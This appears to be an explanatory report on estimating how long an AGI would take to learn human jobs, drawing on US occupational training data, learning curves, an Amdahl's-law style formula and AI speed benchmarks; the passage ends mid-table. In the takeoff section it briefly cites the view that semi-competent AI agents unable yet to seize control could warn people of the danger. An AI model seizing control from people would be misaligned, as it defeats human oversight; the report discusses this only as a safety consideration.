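# Estimating how long an AGI would take to learn human jobs, and why the estimates are fragile

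## Deciding what is being estimated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, as opposed to skill at one game or one kind of problem. Some writers reserve the term for a system that already does most human work. Others apply it to a system that could learn to do that work, much as a bright graduate could become an accountant. This report uses the second meaning, so an AGI here is an AI system that can learn nearly any job a person can learn, whether or not it has learned it yet. Its learning time for a job is the calendar time from its first exposure to the job until it reaches a stated standard of competence. Forecasts of how quickly AGI would change the economy depend on this learning time, even when forecasters don't mention it.

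In December 2024, a user of the web forum LessWrong opened a thread, *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines*, asking for the best case that AGI was five years away or less. Seth Herd, who writes about how to align AI agents built on language models, replied that he expected AGI within five years. By AGI he meant a system general enough to learn new things. He did not think it would do 95% of remote jobs at the outset, because it probably wouldn't be at human level in every area right away. The questioner suspected that some of their disagreement was about definitions, and asked how long it would take to go from "can learn new things" to "doing 95% of remote jobs".

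Herd replied that it was pretty hard to say. He thought that without breakthroughs in learning and memory systems, such agents could take as much as three years to start doing substantial work, then progress slowly towards 95% of jobs as people taught them and they taught themselves. He expected the existing ways of giving a language model a memory, such as storing notes in a searchable database or adjusting the model's weights on new examples, to stay clumsier than human learning for a while.

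The three years in this answer are an upper estimate of the time until substantial work starts, and they hold only if no breakthrough comes. The answer gives no number for the time from there to 95% of jobs. It also mixes two kinds of delay. Herd described a gap between a system that can learn anything and one that is smart enough, and learns well and quickly enough, to do most remote jobs. That gap consists of the time developers need to build a better learner, which depends on the pace of AI research, and the time a given learner needs to pick up the jobs, which depends on the nature of the jobs. A forecaster who wants a number has to estimate the two separately.

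### One word, two dates

Suppose two forecasters agree on everything that will happen. In 2029 a laboratory builds a system that can learn any job. In 2032 copies of it start doing substantial work, and in 2037 they do 95% of remote jobs. (The dates are invented, though the three years between 2029 and 2032 come from Herd.) One forecaster says AGI arrives in 2029, when the system is able to learn any job, and the other says 2037, when its copies are trained workers. No event could settle this eight-year disagreement, because they already agree on what will happen. The reverse case may be worse, since nobody notices it. Two people can both say 2030 and expect almost entirely different things from the following decade.

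Some definitions of AGI describe a learner, while others describe a trained worker. *Real AGI*, a short post that sets out the definition Herd was using, describes a learner. It is a response to "illusory disagreements" over the term, which it proposes to reserve for reasoning, reflective entities with autonomy and the ability to learn continuously from ongoing experience. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a trained worker, defining AGI as AI that could take over more than 95% of economic activity from people at a competitive cost, including jobs that do not exist yet. OpenAI's definition, quoted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also describes a worker: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It sets a higher standard of performance but is less exact about the share of the economy.

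Looser criteria produce much earlier dates. *AGI is Here* declared in February 2026 that AGI had arrived, using criteria its author would have given in 2018, including the ability to think, plan and achieve goals. One reply in the LessWrong thread put the date at 2022 at the latest, on the grounds that ChatGPT was artificial, general and an intelligence. The post that opened the thread cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median time to an even chance of AGI was either 23 or 92 years, depending on how the question was phrased. *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* concludes that debates over AGI timelines become meaningless without an agreed definition. This is a little overstated, because the questioner and Herd also disagreed about a factual question, how long it takes to turn a working prototype into something robust enough for real use (years to decades,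 the questioner thought). But they could see how much of their dispute was factual only after they had separated the learner from the worker.

The date at which a system first counts as AGI also depends on whether the definition includes learning speed. A system that would need forty years to learn accountancy is, strictly speaking, able to learn it. If the definition requires the system to learn at least as fast as a person, that requirement caps the estimate at human training time and settles much of the question in advance. The definition used here has no speed requirement, so a slow learner still counts as AGI and its speed has to be estimated.

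Developers could in principle train AI systems to do a large share of existing jobs, one after another, before anyone has a system that can learn an unfamiliar job unaided. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes AI companies training specific skills into their models before release, supported by a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for tasks such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, making this training pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not imminent. That argument may be too strong, since a company might want the revenue from a pre-trained skill this year even if it expects a general learner in three. When a general learner did arrive, it might start with most of the skills developers had already trained and have little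 left to learn.

### What there is to learn in a job

Job knowledge is everything a fully competent worker knows that a capable newcomer does not. Some of what a tax accountant at a mid-sized firm knows is in print, including the tax code, official guidance, forms, filing deadlines, and the rules of her professional body. Anyone patient enough could find this material in a library, and a language model may well have been trained on most of it.

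She also has tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgment that she has not written down and might not be able to. She can glance at a restaurant's accounts and sense that the cash takings are too low. She knows which of forty possible questions to ask a nervous client, and roughly how aggressive a deduction can be before a tax inspector challenges it. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026) contrasts tacit knowledge with codifiable knowledge, the explicit rules and procedures that fit into manuals and databases. It treats the two as interdependent, because people usually need tacit knowledge to interpret codified knowledge and adapt it to a messy case. In Ide's economic model, outsiders can see how productive an expert is, but novices have to work closely with her to learn how she does it.

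An AGI may not always need something like an apprenticeship to acquire tacit knowledge. Ide notes that AI systems learn from examples, which lets them do work that people once considered inherently human. A firm's archive might hold ten thousand draft returns, each with a senior reviewer's corrections. No one has written the reviewer's judgment down there as a rule, but a system could perhaps recover much of it from the pattern of corrections. Knowledge is called tacit because people can't put it into words, so a machine may still be able to learn it from records. How much it could learn without working alongside the accountant is an open question, and the answer will depend on which records the firm has kept.

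Our accountant also knows things about this one workplace, such as that the firm's software drops a field when it imports last year's data, that one partner wants a phone call before any letter goes out, and that a certain builder runs his household expenses through the company account. This is firm-specific knowledge, useful only with one employer. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay based on discussions with AI researchers, economists and people in business, describes a support specialist at a software company who has to learn to recognise the common problems and find her way around the internal knowledge base, and must then keep up as the company introduces new features and bugs. No published text contains these things, and they change. An AGI would therefore have to keep learning the job after first mastering it. This requires continual learning,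 which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment without a new training run by the developer.

These parts overlap. A client file is both written down and firm-specific, and a feel for when a particular partner is about to lose patience is both firm-specific and tacit. The division is still useful because each part presents a different obstacle to learning. For the printed rules, the obstacle is mostly reading, which computers do quickly. For tacit skill, it is the supply of examples or practice. For firm-specific facts, it is access, because even a very intelligent AGI can't know the builder's household expenses until someone opens the file.

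### Fixing the question

The question "How long would an AGI take to become a tax accountant?" can't be answered until the forecaster specifies the job and the level of competence that counts as having learned it. The job title covers both a seasonal preparer of simple returns and an adviser on cross-border mergers. The competence threshold might be entry level (the firm would hire the system and check all its work), fully productive (it carries a normal load under normal supervision) or expert (colleagues bring it their hard cases). A person can take years to get from one of these levels to another, so a comparison between human and machine is valid only if it uses the same threshold for both. The forecaster should also specify whether cost counts. A system that does the work well at five times an accountant's salary has learned the job, but would fail any definition that requires cost-effective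 replacement.

The next choice is whether to estimate the learning time for one copy of the AGI or for many. In Ide's model, expertise is tied to the person who has it, and each new generation of novices has to acquire it afresh. But a developer can copy a trained AI system. The time until the first copy is competent may therefore be close to the time until a thousand are, at least for the rules and for whatever tacit skill carries over between firms. It won't be close for firm-specific knowledge, because each firm has its own clients and some copy has to learn about them. Many copies can also learn at once and share what they find. A forecaster who imagines one system working through the cases a single worker would handle will get a very different number from one who imagines many copies, though neither is necessarily wrong.

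Starting knowledge matters just as much. A newcomer to the accountant's firm arrives with schooling, arithmetic, some sense of how offices work and probably a degree. An AGI might know every tax statute but have no experience of an office, or, if Patel's supply chain of practice environments already covered bookkeeping, it might have done a great deal of simulated bookkeeping. Its learning time excludes whatever it learned before the clock started, so a developer could make the figure look very small by moving most of the learning into training. This is legitimate, but the forecaster has to say where the clock starts and should account separately for earlier learning.

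Finally, the estimate depends on whether it covers only remote jobs or physical ones too. The question to Herd was about remote jobs. A definition based on 95% of economic activity also includes nursing, roofing and cooking, where the learner needs a body and can practise only as fast as physical processes allow. Tax accountancy is a convenient example because it is nearly all remote, but it makes an AGI look faster at learning jobs than it would be across the whole economy.

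These choices can greatly change the estimate for a single job title. For tax preparers, one question is how long a thousand copies of an AGI, already trained on tax law and past returns, would need to reach entry level at simple personal returns. Another is how long a single copy with a general education would need before one firm's partners trusted it with their most difficult clients. The answers could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and a forecaster could believe both without contradiction.

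### Why learning time bears on takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability or economic effect. Authors set its start and end differently. One might start at the first AGI and stop at a system far beyond any human expert, while another looks only for a jump in economic growth. Learning time affects how takeoff unfolds. If an AGI needs years to learn most jobs, its economic effects arrive gradually, and people can watch half-trained systems at work before fully competent ones exist. If it needs only days, there is almost no such period. Herd thought such a period could be very good for safety, because semi-competent agents that could not yet seize control might alert people to the problem, and months to years of it might be enough for society to adapt.

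Average learning time across the economy could still be a poor guide to takeoff, because the order in which an AGI learns jobs may matter more. AI research is a job, and an AGI that mastered it early could help build better learners, which would then need less time to learn everything else. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* observes that even people relatively sceptical of the risk to humanity's survival now often expect AGI within ten years or less, yet vast disagreement remains over how imminent the danger is. That disagreement could partly be about what happens between the first general learner and the first very powerful system.

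### What learning time leaves out

Learning time starts when an existing AGI first encounters a job. It is separate from the time until someone invents AGI, which most of the LessWrong thread was about. A forecaster can think AGI is fifty years away and still expect it to learn accountancy in a week.

Adoption is harder to separate from learning. Firms may wait for insurers, regulators and their own clients before they let a competent system sign a tax return, and from outside this delay looks the same as time spent learning. The same exchange also covered self-driving cars, which the questioner described as still basically in beta almost two decades after the hype of 2007. Another commenter replied that the technology was essentially solved between 2021 and 2024, and that liability had kept the cars off the roads. The questioner had heard that they still drove badly in winter. Either account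 would explain why few of the cars are on the road. The two delays also interact when knowledge is specific to a firm, because an AGI cannot begin to learn about a firm's clients until the firm lets it in. Slow adoption therefore postpones the start of this part of the learning without slowing it.

The third quantity is the length of task that an AI system can complete. The research organisation METR reports it as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes successfully half the time. The horizon describes what a model can do with the abilities it brings to a task and whatever the task supplies. A horizon of two working days therefore doesn't mean "two days into the job", and a horizon of a year wouldn't mean a year's experience. A model might complete a self-contained sixteen-hour piece of tax analysis in January, do another in March,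 and handle the builder's accounts no better the second time because it had kept nothing from the first.

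## Measuring how long people take to learn a job

An estimate of an AGI's learning time usually starts from how long people take, because people are the only general learners anyone has timed. The human baseline, H, is the time a person needs to reach the chosen competence threshold in the job. The forecaster converts H into machine time, so an error in H produces an error in the estimate. The United States government publishes figures that resemble H for most occupations, but officials use them for career advice and disability claims, and they only roughly suit forecasting.

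### The official scale

The oldest of these figures is Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP), a rating in the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991). O*NET OnLine's *Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP)* defines it as the "lapsed time" a typical worker needs to learn the techniques, acquire the information and develop the facility for average performance in a specific job. It includes vocational courses, apprenticeships, on-the-job training, essential experience in lesser jobs, and the part of a college degree that has a vocational aim. It excludes the time a fully qualified worker needs to get used to a new workplace, so it leaves out much of what is firm-specific, such as the weeks the tax accountant spends learning which partner prefers a phone call.

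The scale has nine levels. Level 1 is a short demonstration, and level 2 is anything longer, up to a month. Levels 3 to 8 have upper limits of three months, six months, one year, two years, four years and ten years, and level 9 is everything above ten years. These bands are wide. A level 8 job, for example, might take anywhere from just over four years to ten, so the rating alone leaves H uncertain by a factor of two and a half.

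Many of the ratings are also old. Marini and Preston, in *Employer Validation of Changing Classifications in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, note that analysts last updated over 80% of the dictionary's 12,761 job titles in 1977. A bookkeeper's rating from that year estimates how long someone took to learn to keep paper ledgers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's main source of labour data, now surveys employers for newer figures. It defines SVP as the minimum preparation for "basic performance", where the older definition has "average performance". The difference matters for H because basic performance is close to entry level and average performance is close to fully productive. But the Bureau's guide to the survey's concepts, *Occupational Requirements Survey* (2025), defines SVP by basic performance and the education, training and experience that make it up by average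 performance. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the wording which level an employer had in mind.

For this survey, Bureau of Labor Statistics staff interview human resources managers, supervisors, owners and sometimes workers about what the job requires, but don't time anyone learning it. *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) reports that about 7,000 of the 15,000 establishments sampled for the 2024 round responded. They supplied about 26,100 job observations, which represent almost 148 million workers. The survey excludes federal employees, farm workers and the self-employed, among others.

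In that round, 1.7% of workers were in jobs that need only a short demonstration of up to four hours, and another 34.2% were in jobs that take longer than that but no more than a month. Among cashiers, 95.9% were in the second group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Half of civilian workers required over 1 year of preparation time* (2023) reports that 53.7% of workers in 2022 were in jobs that took more than a year to prepare for. The share was 93.3% in business and financial operations and 16.8% in food preparation and serving. Together, the two rounds leave only about a tenth of workers in jobs that take between a month and a year, so an "average job" with an H of about six months would describe very few workers. The sum is only a rough guide, because the Bureau advises against comparing different years.

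The estimate depends on how the Bureau of Labor Statistics adds up the time as much as on whom it asks. In the Bureau's *Minimum formal education*, high school counts as no vocational preparation, a bachelor's degree as two to three years and a doctorate as six. Under its *Occupational Requirements Survey Collection Manual* (2023), when an employer accepts several combinations of schooling and experience, the interviewer records the one with the lowest overall SVP level. Independent study and optional exam classes don't count towards a credential. These rules generally lower the figure, which suits a measure of the minimum but makes the figure a poor guide to how much preparation a typical worker had.

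### Job Zones

O\*NET, the Department of Labor's online database of occupations, offers a coarser measure. It sorts occupations into Job Zones by the education, experience and training they need. In October 2025, the database's managers merged the lowest two of the five zones. *O\*NET Job Zones in Transition* (Rivkin and Gregory, 2025) explains that automation and rising skill requirements had left few occupations in the bottom zone. The merged zone ranges from dishwashers to dental laboratory technicians, with on-the-job training that lasts from a few days to a year, so the employer survey is now a much better source for simple jobs.

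Job Zones began as averages of the old SVP ratings, but analysts now assign them mainly from schooling. _Procedures for O*NET Job Zone Assignment_ (Rivkin and Craven, 2021) describes the process under the five-zone system. Two psychologists separately picked a starting zone based on what workers and occupational experts said about the education an occupation needs. A bachelor's degree pointed to Zone 4 and anything beyond it to Zone 5. They then considered experience and on-the-job training, compared the result with similar occupations, and passed disagreements to a senior analyst.

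This probably explains why the SVP range O*NET gives for electricians doesn't match its own description of their training. O*NET puts electricians in Zone 3, which has an SVP range from 6 to just under 7, and level 6 means one to two years. But according to its description of the zone, an electrician completes three or four years of apprenticeship or several years of vocational training, which would be level 7. A forecaster who took H from the zone's SVP range could easily get half the true figure. A Job Zone and a degree requirement also don't count as two separate pieces of evidence about H, because the zone largely restates the degree requirement.

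### Four jobs at three thresholds

To use these figures, a forecaster has to match each one to a competence threshold, which the sources rarely specify. In the table below, basic performance counts as entry level. A finished apprenticeship counts as fully productive, because the Bureau describes apprenticeships as taking workers from no skills to full proficiency. The surgeon's entry-level figure covers only the medical degree, on the view that a new graduate starts work as a resident supervised by senior doctors.

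| Job | Entry level | Fully productive | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | Bureau of Labor Statistics: over 4 hours and up to 1 month, for 95.9% of workers | | |
| Electrician | | O*NET: 3–4 years of apprenticeship; Bureau of Labor Statistics: 5 years in an example from Maryland | |
| Accountant | Bureau of Labor Statistics: 2–3 years, where a bachelor's degree is enough | O*NET: 4 years of college and several years in accounting | |
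| Surgeon | Bureau of Labor Statistics: usually 4–6 years for a professional degree | O*NET: 4 years of college and 5–7 of specialised medical training | |

The last column is empty because none of these sources sets a standard for expertise. The surgeon's nine to eleven years looks low, since an American surgeon normally spends four years at medical school and at least five in residency after college. The accountant's gap between entry level and full productivity is partly due to different counting methods, since the Bureau leaves out the general half of a degree and O*NET counts all four years.

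A time-to-productivity survey could fill the cashier's missing middle cell. In such a survey, managers report how many weeks a new hire takes to carry a normal workload. The count starts on the hire's first day, after any degree or licence, so an accountant whose SVP is measured in years might be fully productive on this measure within months. The survey figure includes the settling-in time that SVP omits, so a forecaster who wants the whole of H needs both. But adding them counts some time twice, because both include on-the-job training, which employers required for 80.9% of workers in 2024. A manager who says "fully productive after twelve weeks" may also be recalling the end of a probation period rather than when the hire reached a normal workload.

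### What more experience adds

H at a higher threshold depends on how much people keep improving after they become competent, which personnel psychologists have studied for decades. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) combined four independent studies with 1,474 people in total. It estimated how experience affects workers' knowledge of the job, their scores on job sample tests (in which they do part of the work), and their supervisors' ratings. It used path analysis, which separates a variable's direct effect from its effect through another variable. Experience might improve someone's performance by teaching her more about the job, or it might do so without adding anything she could write down in a test.

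Job knowledge seems to matter a great deal to job performance. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reviewed hundreds of studies and reported a correlation of 0.80 between general cognitive ability and job knowledge in civilian jobs, and the same correlation between job knowledge and performance. If these figures are right, clever newcomers have a large advantage, mostly because they learn more about the job. This is encouraging for anyone who expects a very capable AGI to learn quickly, but the correlations are based on how much workers know and don't measure how many months they took to learn it.

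Skill may take longer to acquire than knowledge. *The Role of Early Supervisory Experience in Supervisor Performance* tested a similar model on 570 soldiers in their second tour. Experience affected their proficiency as supervisors more than their knowledge of supervising, while ability affected their knowledge more than their proficiency. If this holds outside the army, an AGI might master the written part of a job almost at once and still need a lot of practice. But this is one sample, and supervising soldiers is an unusual job.

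Years are a crude measure of practice. *Work Experience and Job Performance*, a blog post on a meta-analysis, reports that performance was more closely related to the amount of experience than to the time spent, and that experience of the particular task mattered more than experience of the organisation. An accountant who has prepared two thousand returns in three years has probably learned more than one who has prepared two hundred in ten.

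The gains from practice usually come quickly at first and then tail off. In pooled data on 16,058 workers, the correlation between experience and performance was highest in groups with little experience on average, which is roughly what a flattening curve would produce. (It was also higher in jobs that make low cognitive demands, so years of service say least about performance in the jobs that take longest to learn.)

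H depends heavily on the exact shape of the tail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trainee accountant reaches 80% of full performance after four months. Her performance after t months, as a fraction of the maximum, could be t/(t + 1). It could also be 1 − e^(−0.402t), if she closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap each month. Both curves pass through 80% at four months.

| Share of full performance | First curve, t/(t + 1) | Second curve, 1 − e^(−0.402t) |
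|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 months | 4 months |
| 95% | 19 months | 7.4 months |
| 99% | 99 months | 11.4 months |

An employer who watched her for the first four months could not confidently tell which curve she was on. Yet setting the threshold at 99% multiplies H by about three on one curve and about twenty-five on the other. Psychologists have fitted both kinds of curve to practice data, so a forecaster's extrapolation from entry level to expert depends largely on which curve the forecaster chooses.

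Some people may never reach the expert threshold. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, conclude that cognitive ability still predicts job performance after extensive experience. If so, the differences between workers don't simply disappear with time. H for an expert is then the time taken by those who reached the threshold, and it might not exist for a typical worker.

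### Which way the figures err

Required schooling can make H too high. Employers may ask for a degree because it shows that an applicant is able and persistent, whatever she learned while getting it, which economists call signalling. The Bureau's interviewers record what the employer requires, so a degree that serves only as a signal still adds two or three years to H. In 2022 employers required a bachelor's degree for 69.4% of workers in business and financial operations, and nobody knows how much of the time spent on those degrees went into learning the job.

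Licences and apprenticeships have a similar effect, because they often set a minimum time that a fast learner can't shorten. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ORS occupational profiles* show that 40.4% of workers had jobs that required a credential in 2024. The Bureau's manual gives the example of a commercial pilot's licence, which it says requires 1,500 hours of flying. Because the manual also gives a legal limit of 1,200 flying hours a year, interviewers record 1.25 years, rather than the under nine months it would take at forty hours a week. Neither figure measures how long a person needs to learn to fly an airliner. Regulators would decide whether an AGI faces the same legal minimum, so that is a question about adoption.

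Calendar time also includes many hours when the learner isn't training. The Bureau converts training hours to years at forty hours a week for fifty-two weeks, so a five-year apprenticeship takes 10,400 of the 43,800 hours in five calendar years. Even during those 10,400 hours, an apprentice electrician spends some of his time carrying cable or repeating work he mastered long ago. Recording H in hours as well as years is useful because a learner that doesn't sleep could fit the same hours of training into fewer years.

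Other errors make H too low. People who learn slowly tend to leave or never get in, so surgeons' training times describe a small group whom medical schools picked for being good at learning. In the study of soldiers, ability also affected who gained supervisory experience, apparently because the army gave it to those who had already shown promise. Unless researchers allow for ability, this selection also makes experience look more effective than it is, because the experienced group was better to begin with.

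The largest omission is everything a person learns before training for a job. The Bureau counts no time for general education, or for learning to talk, judge distances or notice that somebody is annoyed. In 2025, 82% of construction labourers needed no formal education for their jobs, but most of that group (74.1% of all construction labourers) still had to be able to read. Learning to read takes a child years and adds nothing to SVP. So H for an accountant could be two years (the vocational part of a degree), about seven (college and three years of work) or well over twenty (everything since birth). Each is reasonable for some AGI, depending on what the system already knows when the timing starts. Errors in the other direction won't necessarily cancel this one.

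### Rating tacit knowledge

Human training time should be most informative for the parts of a job that rely on tacit knowledge, which nobody can hand over in a manual. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had three AI models score more than 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 for how much tacit knowledge they need. Because the index measures how easily machines could take over a task, 0 marks the most tacit tasks. In his instructions to the models, he scored entering data from paper forms as 2, coordinating catering and transport for an event as 1, and inspecting the venue as 0, on the grounds that an inspector has to know where to look and what the customer left unsaid.

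The models mostly gave similar scores. Across the whole index, which covers tacit knowledge and three other properties of tasks, scores from OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet correlated at 0.81. Scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the others less closely, and it returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks. The models' scores differed least on tacit knowledge. Schaal also found that better-paid occupations need more tacit knowledge, which is plausible. But he did not check the scores against human raters, and models trained on much the same text could share the same errors.

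The scores are of little use for estimating time, even if they are right. Schaal instructs the models to consider whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it takes years of training and seniority. A low score therefore partly reflects the long time people take to reach that task, so using it as separate evidence for a long H would be circular. The scores also have no unit, so the step from 2 to 1 might stand for a month of practice in one occupation and three years in another. Adding up the scores of a job's tasks would not give its H, because a person can learn several tacit skills during the same year.

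Weighting the tasks by working time doesn't solve this. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* that O*NET does not record how long a single instance of a task takes. To estimate this, they had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer, then found durations that fit both those rankings and a normal working day. For massage therapists, tasks that an earlier index marked as exposed to AI made up 44% of the list but only 16% of the hours. Weighting by hours gives a better measure of what workers do all day, but it is little help in estimating learning time, because a task can take up very little of the working year and most of the training. For example, a surgeon may rarely have to control a sudden haemorrhage, but a hospital would not let her operate alone until she could.

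## Converting human training time into machine time

If a person takes four years to learn a job, it is tempting to divide the four years by however many times faster an AGI thinks. The result is nearly always too short, because fast thinking can't hurry everything that happened in those years, such as a client taking three weeks to find a receipt. A more careful forecaster splits the human training time into a part that would go at the machine's speed and a part that wouldn't, converts each separately, and adds the results. The formula below comes from no single forecaster and simply condenses this reasoning:

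T = H × e × [(1 − w)/s + w/p]

T is the AGI's learning time and H is the human baseline, both in years. The experience multiplier, e, is how much experience the AI needs relative to a person, so if e is 2, the AI must work through twice as many tax returns as a person to become competent. The waiting share, w, is the fraction of human learning time spent on events that faster thinking cannot speed up. The speed-up, s, is how many times faster than a person the AI gets through the rest of the learning. The pooling gain, p, is the factor by which many copies shorten the waiting part by learning at the same time and sharing results.

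### Deriving the formula

A trainee who takes H years spends w × H of them waiting and (1 − w) × H reading, practising and thinking. An AI that needs e times as much experience must do e times as much of both. It reads, practises and thinks s times faster, so that part takes e × (1 − w) × H / s years. Its speed doesn't shorten the waiting, but copies can wait in many places at once and pool what they learn, which cuts the waiting by a factor of p, to e × w × H / p years. Adding the two parts gives the formula, H × e × ((1 − w) / s + w / p).

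In an illustrative example, H is 4 years, e is 1, w is 0.3, s is 10 and p is 3. A person spends 2.8 years on active learning and 1.2 years waiting. The AI needs 0.28 years for the active learning and 0.4 years for the waiting, so T is 0.68 years, or about eight months. Waiting makes up 30% of the person's training time but about 59% of the AI's.

Adding the two parts assumes that the AI learns nothing else while it waits. If it could do all its reading and practice during the waits, T would be the longer of the two parts, 0.4 years. A real learner would probably manage some overlap, so with these inputs T is between five and eight months.

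### The floor

A faster machine shortens only the active part. This is what happens to the example as s rises and everything else stays the same:

| Speed-up (s) | Active part (years) | Waiting part (years) | T (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

However large s becomes, T cannot fall below H × e × w/p, which here is 0.4 years. Raising s from 10 to 100 saves about three months, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 saves about nine days. Past a speed-up of 10 or so, a forecaster learns more by checking w and p than by refining s. For example, with no pooling (p = 1), the minimum would be 1.2 years.

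Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. However much engineers sped up that function, the whole program would run at most four times faster, because the other quarter would take as long as before. In the formula for learning time, this is the case where w = 0.25 and both e and p are 1.

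The original argument, in Amdahl (1967), has no equations. Gene Amdahl was responding to the claim that significant advances in computing could come only from linking many computers together. He estimated that 40% of the instructions in typical production runs were for managing data, which he called "housekeeping" and which seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this work but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the sequential rate.

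The analogy with learning fails in one respect. Extra processors don't speed up the sequential part of a program, but extra copies of an AGI can shorten the time spent waiting, because a thousand copies can wait for a thousand clients at the same time.

Amdahl's limit also assumes that the problem stays the same size. In a note printed with a 2007 reissue of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential share can become negligible when the problem grows with the machine. Similarly, a fast learner might study far more than a trainee could, perhaps every return in the firm's archive, and then need fewer live cases. The formula could represent this only through a lower e.

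### Why e matters so much

Because e multiplies both parts, it also changes the floor. At e = 10, the floor rises from 0.4 to 4 years and the job in the example takes 6.8 years, longer than a person needs, even though the machine thinks ten times faster. At e = 0.1, the job takes about 25 days. A tenfold error in e always produces a tenfold error in T, whereas a tenfold error in s would change the example's result only to 0.43 or 3.2 years.

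A single value of e is a simplification. The AI might need ten times as much reading and practice as a person but no more live cases, in which case T would be 2.8 + 0.4, or 3.2 years. Or it might learn from text as efficiently as a person but need ten times as many live cases, in which case T would be 0.28 + 4, or about 4.3 years. Researchers could measure both values by giving an AI and some human trainees the same unfamiliar material and recording how much of each kind of experience they needed to pass the same test. To measure p, they would also have to compare one copy learning from live work with many copies sharing notes.

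### Measuring the speed-up

The easiest speed to look up is how fast a language model produces text, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. In early November 2026, the *LLM Leaderboard* from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis listed 67 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 94 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at their maximum reasoning settings. The two fastest models, Mercury 2.5 and Celeris-1, produced 1,178 and 1,581.

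GPT-6 Astra writes about 3,000 words a minute, by the usual rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of an English word. That speed is 75 times as fast as someone typing 40 words a minute, and Celeris-1 would be nearly 1,800 times as fast. A forecaster who used either figure as s would make several mistakes.

Models need very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, the published tokens-per-second rate includes reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working towards its answer. A model that reasons at length can therefore have a high rate and still be slow to finish. In the early November table, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 30 tokens per second and MiMo-V2.6-Pro produced 41. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* used minutes per task as its headline measure of speed,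 and Kimi was faster, at 37 minutes to MiMo's almost 44.

The token rate also leaves out the time that a model's tools take to run, such as when it executes a program. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted this time in AA-Briefcase, a test of producing financial models, board presentations and similar documents. Claude Fable 5 used about 139,000 tokens per task at about 91 tokens per second, which takes roughly 25 minutes, and its tools ran for another three minutes. Tools accounted for about 12% of the time on the test as a whole, so by Amdahl's reasoning, even a model that produced text instantly would finish such tasks only about eight times faster.

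Changes to the software around a model can speed it up too. At release, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times faster than its predecessor. It credited the gain to both the model's efficiency and an update to the software the model uses to operate a computer.

Direct comparisons with people at work give much lower figures than 75. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers with relevant experience and gave the same 16 tasks to four AI agents. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. On tasks that both groups completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, or were about 8.5 times faster. This figure excludes the tasks that agents failed, which presumably include much of the harder work.

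METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says only that agents are typically "several times faster" than people on tasks they complete. It attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they can often write code in one go and need to look up less.

This explanation is bad news for anyone who wants to use these figures for s. An agent that has little to look up already knows most of what the task requires. A system learning an unfamiliar job would have to look things up and make repeated attempts, so its advantage over a human trainee would probably be smaller. Wang and colleagues found that agents took 96.4% fewer actions than people on the tasks both completed. Together with the time saved, this implies that each agent action took about three times as long as a human one. (The comparison is rough, because the agents' actions were larger, and typing an entire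 file could count as one.)

Timing a finished task doesn't measure how fast a model learns, because a model can finish a task without learning anything from it. To measure s for learning, researchers could teach an AI and some human trainees the tax code of an invented country, and time how long each took to pass the same test on new cases. That time would depend on both e and s. A system that worked ten times faster but needed ten times as many exercises would take as long as a person, so the researchers would have to count the exercises as well as the hours to separate the two.

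A robotics benchmark from Artificial Analysis (2026) already has part of this design. Each model controls a simulated humanoid robot and practises each task for five episodes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. The benchmark would come closer to measuring s if it timed how long each model had to practise to reach a fixed score, instead of scoring each model after a fixed amount of practice.

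The units of s also have to match those of H. The figure of 8.5 compares hours spent on a task, while H is in calendar years. Running around the clock instead of forty hours a week raises s by another factor of 4.2, to about 36. In the example, this reduces T from 0.68 to 0.48 years, and most of the remaining time is the floor. The extra hours don't shorten the waiting part, because clients are unavailable then.

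### Taking a job apart hour by hour

Nobody publishes waiting shares for occupations, so a forecaster has to estimate w by going through what trainees do all day. The table does this for one year of a trainee tax accountant's time, with invented hours.

| Activity | Hours | What sets the pace | Counts towards w? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tax law, guidance and old files | 400 | The trainee | No |
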